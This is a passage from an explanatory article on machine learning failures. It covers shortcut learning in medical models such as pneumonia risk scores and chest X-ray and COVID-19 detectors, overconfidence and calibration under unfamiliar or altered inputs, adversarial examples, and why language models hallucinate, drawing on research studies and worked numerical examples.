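Other terms reflected doctors' decisions less obviously. Most patients had no reading for blood urea nitrogen, a substance that builds up when the kidneys fail. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. If a hospital began testing everybody, this pattern would disappear even though nobody's health had changed.

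Risk also jumped slightly at the ages of 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the earlier jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the jump at 86 may be an artefact, since the estimates are less certain at that age. A sharp treatment rule can produce such a step. If doctors treated everyone with a blood test result above 100 and nobody below it, patients at 101 could do better than patients at 99, and a model would learn that a result just above 100 lowers risk.

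In the 2024 interview, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. This is an experienced researcher's impression rather than a count, and Caruana helped develop the additive models that reveal such patterns. But the pneumonia data contain several suspected cases in a single table of 46 facts.

### Hospital signals in chest X-rays

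Asthma is at least related to pneumonia, but a model can also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Many of the best-studied examples come from chest X-rays.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled these images also counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

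A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A model can score higher on the mixture than on either part if it can identify which hospital an image came from. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the other images came from the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image correctly orders most pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. Zech and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.861 for this ranking, which uses nothing in the X-ray itself.

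A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right, but cropping them out would not remove the shortcut. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, almost three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, later showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays.

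To test whether differences between hospitals cause a network to use these signals, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
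| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on images from the same two hospitals and, generally, the worse it scored on images from Indiana. When the diagnosis was equally common at both hospitals, the gap between these scores almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue, because the team changed little else. The exact Indiana scores are less certain, since only 39 of the images there were positive. The score of 0.641, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.552 to 0.730.

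Developing a model for a single hospital may not avoid the problem. Another network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two locations used machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia (32.8% and 41.1%). The emergency images were also stored with black and white reversed, which the team noticed only when they looked through them afterwards.

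Pooling data may have helped performance in Indiana, where the network trained on both hospitals' original data scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on one hospital each, although the confidence intervals overlap. The shortcut's clearest effect was that a buyer who had seen the 0.931 score would have badly overestimated how well the network would perform elsewhere.

### COVID-19 detectors

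COVID-19 datasets had an extreme version of the same fault. Early in 2020 there were few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so researchers gathered them from journal articles and websites and took negative cases from older hospital archives. As a result, every difference between the two sources perfectly separated positive cases from negative ones.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They trained networks on 408 COVID-19 X-rays from a public collection and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models had the same gap. A difference in what "positive" meant does not explain the loss, because the original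 networks had the same gap when the team counted a Spanish case as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then swapped the left–right markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million in the negative one. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison, and the markers had a significantly greater effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

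The networks also used some real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, it altered the lungs in medically sensible ways as well as the markers and borders. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The loss of half the performance in Spain supports much of this conclusion. The rest of their evidence is less direct. They show that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray in new hospitals too, but they don't show how much their COVID-19 detectors relied on either.

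Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on their own test set and poorly on the other, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods, and these differences may have been enough to mislead the networks.

Networks could also use age as a shortcut. Some COVID-19 studies took their ordinary pneumonia cases from databases that include children, and *Explainable Machine Learning for COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification With Texture-Based Features Extraction* warns that age-related features may bias such studies. Children's chests look different from adults', and hospitals usually X-ray them with less radiation. According to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, all 5,856 images in a public pneumonia collection from Guangzhou, China, are of children,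 while children make up less than 1% of the NIH images. If a developer took the pneumonia cases from a collection like Guangzhou's and the COVID-19 cases from adults, a network could separate the two diseases perfectly by telling children from adults.

These faults were part of a wider weakness in the field. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* cites a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, who found that none of the models they examined was robust and reproducible enough for routine clinical use. DeGrave said in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

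### Whether newer models still do this

The studies above used networks that were each trained for a single dataset. Newer medical systems start from foundation models, which are trained on very large and varied collections before being adapted to a task. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that shortcuts are still common in them, although the size of the effect varies widely.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays, then checked whether models changed their scores for other diseases. All four models they tested did, including two foundation models. Ark+, the foundation model whose scores changed least, still raised its scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points when they added a lung mass. Signs of one disease apparently make these models more likely to report others.

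Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator sometimes added findings the team had not asked for. For most of the other diseases, radiologists found an enlarged heart in 35–50% of edited images, and the share was even higher when the team had asked for fluid in the lungs. But the enlarged hearts can't easily explain why a lung mass raised the score for every finding. Training a network on both real and edited images greatly reduced the effect but introduced a milder opposite error, in which the network tended to miss one disease when another was present.

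Chest drains are a shortcut that arises from treatment, as in the asthma problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to let the air out, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a patient who already has a drain. A network that relies on the tube will do well on those X-rays but may miss the untreated patient in the emergency department, who most needs the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and only 0.770 on images without.

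Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model that learned from both X-rays and medical text. They left its image-processing network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top of it. The gap was far smaller, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the shortcut has gone. Software had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images the researchers inspected were labelled "no drain" but contained one. Scores calculated within each group may also conceal some of the reliance on drains, because a drain cannot help to rank patients who all have one. The NIH and Mount Sinai scores similarly looked ordinary when taken separately.

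Models that answer written questions about an X-ray can also use the question itself as a shortcut. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, giving two of them only the text. One of these two, MedGemma-27B-text, answered 55.3% correctly, beating two systems that also received the image. On a block of 452 questions about findings that were all present, it scored 91.8% because it usually answered yes.

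The team then kept each question the same but replaced the X-ray with one from a patient for whom the opposite answer was right. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, never changed a correct answer, because it answered yes to every question. Four systems used the image but changed only 48–60% of their correct answers after this swap. They also changed 18–26% of their correct answers when the new X-ray required the same answer as the original, so some of the changes were responses to irrelevant differences between patients.

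On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems all had openly published weights, so these results don't show how well the strongest proprietary models would do.

### Why a test set from the same source misses both faults

Developers normally draw the training and test sets at random from one collection, so both contain the same misleading patterns. If the hospital sent patients with asthma in the training set to intensive care, it did the same with those in the test set, and if Mount Sinai's markers correlated with pneumonia in the training set, they also do in the test set.

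Such a test can even give the more dangerous model a better score. In the invented hospital above, 8.4% of patients with asthma die under existing care. A model that gives each of them a risk of 8.4% has an average cross-entropy of 0.29 on new patients from that hospital. A model that gives them 30% scores 0.43. The 30% figure is their risk without intensive care, which is the number needed to decide whom to send home. Lower scores are better, so the developer would choose the model whose predictions lead to people with asthma being sent home. An expert who corrects the asthma term should therefore expect the test score to get slightly worse.

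Testing a model at another hospital works well for exposing a shortcut specific to one hospital, as the results from Indiana and Valencia show, but it fails when the misleading pattern is the same everywhere. Most hospitals treat asthma patients with pneumonia quickly and treat collapsed lungs with chest drains. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on such common practices may perform well at new hospitals and still be of little use to doctors. DeGrave and colleagues make a similar point about sex and patient positioning.

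Changing one input at a time, such as a marker, a whole X-ray or the asthma entry in a record, is more informative. It shows what a model relies on without requiring data from another hospital. But it cannot show the correct risk for an untreated patient with asthma. Measuring that risk directly would require outcomes from untreated patients, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to obtain such data is usually unethical. Until better evidence exists, the correction has to rest on what doctors already know about asthma.

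## Confident errors on unfamiliar or altered inputs

Networks can receive inputs that fit none of their labels or that their training hardly covered. Houben and colleagues give the example of an automated car that comes across a carnival or a cycling competition. Slight changes to a familiar scene can also cause errors. In all these cases a network may give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that confidence is often the only clue a user has about whether to trust the answer.

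### Why a classifier always has an answer

The driving networks score each label separately, so they can reject all of them. Many other classifiers have to choose exactly one label, which prevents contradictory labels but also rules out the answer "none of these". The last layer gives each label *k* a score *s*ₖ, which can be any number, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

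confidence in label *k* = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + ...]

A classifier with the labels shark, trout and dog might give a photograph of a bicycle scores of −3, −6 and −7, respectively. Softmax would turn these into 94% confidence in "shark". Scores of 10, 7 and 6 would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 94% reflects how far the "shark" score exceeds the other two, not how much the photograph looks like a shark. Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because every training photograph shows one of the three animals.

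Adding the option "none of the above" helps only somewhat. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) tested eight models that answer written questions about images. When the right answer was missing and the other options were plausible, the models picked a wrong one 32–60% of the time. They almost never chose "I don't know". All eight chose "none of the above" more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

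Models are more likely to reject a list with no correct answer when the wrong options are implausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models choosing from written lists picked "none of the above" for 93–100% of lists filled with random wrong choices, but for only 7–37% of lists from a collection of European Court of Human Rights cases. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that six models answering questions about videos were nearly as confident without the correct option as with it.

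### Why confidence can grow with distance

A network's confidence can stay high or even rise as inputs become less like its training data. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported high-confidence predictions for images that people could not recognise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network, confidence far from the data rises towards 1 in almost every direction.

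ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so each unit in a ReLU network is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its sum unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so every label's score is a linear function of the input. The on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear functions.

Multiplying all of an input's numbers by a growing factor *t* moves the input outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one. From then on, the score of each label *k* has the form *m*ₖ*t* + *b*ₖ. The lead of the label with the largest slope grows without limit, and softmax turns this lead into a confidence that approaches 1. The proof requires that no two labels have identical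 weights within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

Suppose the scores in the last region are 0.3*t* + 1 for "cat" and 0.1*t* + 2 for "dog". The lead of "cat" is 0.2*t* − 1, and with two labels the softmax formula simplifies to:

confidence in "cat" = 1 / [1 + exp(−(0.2*t* − 1))]

| *t* | Score for cat | Score for dog | Confidence in cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
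| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 7 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 16 | 7 | 0.9999 |

If all the training examples had *t* between 0 and 10, this network would be more confident outside that range than within it. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number. Dividing by 3 lowers the confidence at *t* = 50 to 0.95, but the confidence reaches 0.9999 again at *t* = 140. The problem comes from the network's design, not from classification itself. Hein and colleagues also prove that if the scores depend on the distance to the training examples, as in the older radial basis function network, confidence becomes nearly equal for all labels far from those examples.

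The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. To test whether the effect still occurs within this limit, the team scaled up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then moved the pixels back into the valid range. For each of four networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

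Overconfidence was milder on less extreme inputs. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on its test photographs, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise. It was wrong about every house number, since it had no label for digits. Its confidence still helped distinguish test photographs from house numbers, with an AUC of 0.85. Extra training that penalised confidence on noise lowered the average to 26% for house numbers and 10% for noise, the minimum possible with ten labels, without increasing the test error. But on photographs of other everyday things, which look more like the training data, average confidence was still 76%.

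### What calibration promises

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 800 should be correct. If only 650 are, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Researchers usually group answers by confidence and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. If the same model also gives 500 answers with 95% confidence and 450 of them are correct, its expected calibration error is:

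(1,000 × 0.15 + 500 × 0.05) / 1,500 ≈ 0.12

In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, engineers at the car supplier Bosch, list unreliable confidence among the main safety concerns about neural networks. They explain that if confidence were reliable, a car could respond to low confidence by relying more on its other sensors, beginning an emergency manoeuvre or handing control to the driver.

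Good calibration on test data does not guarantee good calibration on other data, because it is an average over one kind of input. In the pneumonia data, 10.9% of patients died, so a model that gave every patient a 10.9% risk would be perfectly calibrated there. At a hospital where 5% of patients die, the same model would estimate about twice the actual average risk. If none of the labels fits an input, any confidence is too high because every possible answer is wrong.

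In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used satellite and aerial images to test simple classifiers built on 16 image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers. On clean images, the average accuracy was 84% and the calibration error was about 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 15% and the calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Almost all the models were overconfident, so declining to answer when confidence was low would not have avoided the errors.

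Confidence did not fall with accuracy, and that is the fault. The loss of accuracy is excusable, since cloud covered the entire image at that level and a person might have done no better. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several networks could fix the overconfidence. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Other classifiers have done better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs with three older ones on everyday photographs. The newer ones were underconfident on ordinary test images, and their calibration improved as the researchers degraded the images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) also found that classifiers built on foundation models were better calibrated under changed conditions.

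Hekler and colleagues help reconcile these results with their finding that degraded images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in every design. This worsened calibration in the overconfident models but cancelled part of the original error in the underconfident ones. The underconfident models' good calibration on degraded images therefore comes partly from two errors offsetting each other, and it can disappear when a developer corrects one of them. EVA, one of the newer designs, had a larger calibration error on severely degraded images after recalibration on clean images than without it.

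### Small changes

Ordinary inputs can also cause errors. Between two nearly identical frames, one of the driving models added "green" to a traffic light that it had correctly labelled red. This error was detectable because the two labels contradicted each other. If the red score had also dropped below 0.5, the model would have output only "green", which is admissible and much more dangerous. Comparing it with the previous frame might not have exposed the error, because lights do turn from red to green.

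People also find it hard to guess which changes will matter. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available vision-language models with questions about images altered in 49 ways. On a general perception test, strong darkening lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average, but a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The worst alterations, which resampled or warped the image, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

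Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 strongest alterations did. Some of that drop may not reflect real errors, since inverting a picture can change the correct answer to a question about which object is on top. Depending on the model, 64–90% of mild changes lowered the score by at most one point, so a developer who tried only a few could easily miss a harmful one.

### Deliberately altered inputs

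Random changes to an image mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes that add up. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and summing the results, and every pixel changes by 1% of its range. If the changes are random, the score typically moves by about 0.01. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, it moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is 100 times as far and enough to turn a tie between two labels into 73% against 27%. Both altered images may look the same as the original to a person.

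Real networks are more complex, but they also combine thousands of small signals that people don't notice, so an attacker can alter an input to cause an error that no person would make. Szegedy and colleagues described such errors in 2013, and researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

Confidence is a particularly poor warning sign of errors on altered inputs. When Hein and colleagues altered test photographs of animals and vehicles, changing no pixel by more than a tenth of its range, the ordinary network's average confidence rose from 95% to 100%. In a randomly chosen pair of one original and one altered photograph, the altered one would have the higher confidence about 97% of the time, so a rule that trusted the more confident answer would favour the attacker.

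Developers can estimate how often accidental errors occur by testing a network on random cases, but an attacker can deliberately choose a case that causes an error. Even if only one image in a billion fools a network, someone who can produce that image at will can cause the error every time. Such errors are therefore a security problem as well as a reliability problem, and a test score on random images does not measure the security risk. Willers and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to fool a car by changing something in its surroundings, without breaking into its computer. Such an attack is also easier to repeat on a large scale than tampering with each vehicle's camera data.

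Defences have improved, but models can still be fooled. In 2018, training networks on altered images was the only practical defence Hein and colleagues knew of that nobody had since broken. Mathematical guarantees existed too, but were reasonably strong only for small networks. Malik (2026) reports in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that models combining images and text are still vulnerable through the part that processes images, and that large-scale training on altered images makes them considerably more robust. However, Jia and MaungMaung (2026) found in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that some models trained this way became more vulnerable to misleading images that nobody had altered pixel by pixel.

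### Do people make the same errors?

People also misread unfamiliar images, and they are no longer clearly better than machines at recognizing them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, designed to make images unlike anything in the models' training data. It compared dozens of models with 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and easily beat them on the other three. People might have done better with more time, although drivers often have less than 2.5 seconds to recognize what they see.

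The errors themselves were different. Li and colleagues measured whether people and models failed on the same images, using a scale on which 1 means exactly the same failures and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Suppose a person and a model are each right 80% of the time. By chance, both would be right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. If *A* is the share on which this actually happens, then:

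error consistency = (*A* − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68)

The models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.4. In this example, a score of 0.4 would mean the two were both right or both wrong on 81% of images, only 13 percentage points more than expected by chance.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, make the missing comparison between one person and another. People's failures on distorted images overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's. People also got worse gradually as distortions increased, whereas models performed very well on some distortions and failed abruptly on others. Most of the models were older image classifiers, and the models trained on both images and text made the most human-like errors.

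The strongest models of late 2026 still have a different pattern of errors from people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, while individual people answered 91% of a subset correctly. This is a strong result for the models because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people could answer and that some earlier model had failed.

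But the five best models averaged only 86% when they had to answer each of four versions of a question correctly four times. About 73% of all the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a detail the researchers had changed. The models rarely declined to give a definite answer when they were wrong. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39% of the failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, but nobody checked how often the models expressed doubt when they were right.

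People and models also found different subjects difficult. In the larger set of questions that Kelly and colleagues started from, people were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones, while the reverse was true of the models. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. So although people also make errors, and the comparison is fair as far as frequency goes, what people find difficult is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

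Because these errors differ from the ones people make, a person can in principle catch many of them. A second model may be a weaker check. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one set of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. The models answered that question incorrectly in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three combined.

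## False and absurd statements by language models

Language models also make confident errors when answering ordinary text questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its sources. For example, a language model asked more than once for Kalai's birthday gave different dates. Each date was plausible by itself, but together they contradicted one another. A user who asked only once would not have seen this sign of error.

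### How next-word training rewards a plausible guess

A language model starts as a network that predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of texts. The network gives every possible next word a probability, and the training loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the word that came next. To write, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

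Suppose an obituary in the training data reads "Maria Lind was born on 4 April", and the network has never encountered her. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on the date is ln 365 ≈ 5.9. If it puts 90% on a phrase like "an unknown date" and spreads only 10% over the dates, its loss is 8.2. Obituaries usually give a date, so training favours guessing one. When a network trained this way later writes a sentence about Lind, the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The grammar and spelling will be fine, because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training texts.

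Errors in the training texts make the problem worse, but this example doesn't depend on them. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version of the point by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a finished statement is valid.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random but plausible errors. A language model can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to the question. If *V* is the number of valid answers, then:

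error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *δ* measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

For Lind's birthday, there are 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The network gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every answer. Its sorting error is 0.5 because valid answers make up half the pile and it misclassifies only those. It accepts nothing, so *δ* is zero, and the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The actual error rate is 99.7%.

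A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem allows for this because *δ* would then be very large, but the model would predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues show that when *δ* is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the training loss, so next-word training tends to keep *δ* small. The bound therefore matters for models that have just finished this training. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

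### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often a model lacks the fact it needs. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the data must be missing many other birthdays, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after next-word training. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear many times in the training data.

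This result assumes that the facts are independent and follow no pattern. It also needs a lot of data, because one of the terms subtracted from the bound is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million.

Language models have often invented references to books and articles. These hallucinations need another explanation, because real titles are usually repeated in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

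Whether a statement counts as a hallucination also depends on the definition. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory did not take truth into account. It defined a fact as anything the source of the documents might contain, so a true statement from a model trained on Wikipedia counted as a hallucination if it was absent from Wikipedia. The newer theory avoids this problem by letting researchers choose what counts as an error, such as false statements.

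### Why grading rewards guessing

After next-word training, developers train their models further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models undermines this effort by rewarding guesses. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

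Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. A guess that is right with probability *p* is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*):

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed for a guess to pay | Average value of a guess at 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.1 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.8 |
| 3 | above 75% | −2.6 |
| 9 | above 90% | −8.0 |

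The size of the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking of models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is ahead on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −51 and the newer one −4. A program that declined every question would score 0, higher than both.

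In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Their 2026 paper adds an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers to a question agreed, and declined to answer if they did not.

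This simple check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When each question stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the models used the check to choose the better of their two answers instead of declining.

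This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful correction, but it doesn't show how often developers have rejected one for this reason. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy. Telling a model about the penalty is also not a complete remedy. Without the check, all four models still guessed so often at penalties of 3 and 9 that they would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

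### False facts, unfaithful answers and lapses of common sense

When a language model states a false fact, such as an invented birthday, finding the error takes outside information. Letting the model search the web often helps, though ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. An answer can also contradict a source the user supplied, for example by changing a dose when summarizing a patient's notes. Anyone with the source can find this error by comparing it with the answer.

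Language models can give factually false answers far more often than unfaithful ones. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions likely to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5's answers were factually false 25.15% of the time and unfaithful 0.73% of the time. For Claude Opus, the rates were 33.01% and 0.85%. The low rates of unfaithfulness may not hold for summaries of long documents, since GPT-5's answers averaged about eight words and had little room to contradict anything.

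Some errors are lapses of common sense, in which the model has everything it needs to work out the answer but still gets it wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in pieces (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

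Reasoning is less helpful when everyday and formal logic disagree. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models were nearly perfect when everyday inferences matched formal logic, and substantially worse when they did not. For example, if someone says "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn", most people would infer that they won't be paid unless they mow it. Formal logic doesn't support that inference, but a model that rejects it has misunderstood the offer.

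### Easy questions that strong models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam*, a test by Kelly and colleagues, distinguishes between models that can answer a question and models that answer it reliably. Its 544 questions form 136 groups, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill. The team ran every question six times on each of 18 models. From these runs, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

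For the five best models, this is the difference between the 96–98% and the 86% reported earlier. The table gives results by task for some current models, with one small model for comparison:

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times | Arithmetic and symbol tasks, all 16 | Vision tasks, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
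| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Any score must fall when it requires 16 right answers instead of one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 right only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right in six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. In the Claude scores, some refusals and unfinished answers count as wrong. Counting them as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

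A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in the group. Each of the 12 best models failed just one of the four questions in 61–85% of the groups where it failed any. In these groups, the model had the skill, but something about one picture or wording made it fail. Someone who checked a model on three similar questions could easily conclude that it was safe to use on the fourth.

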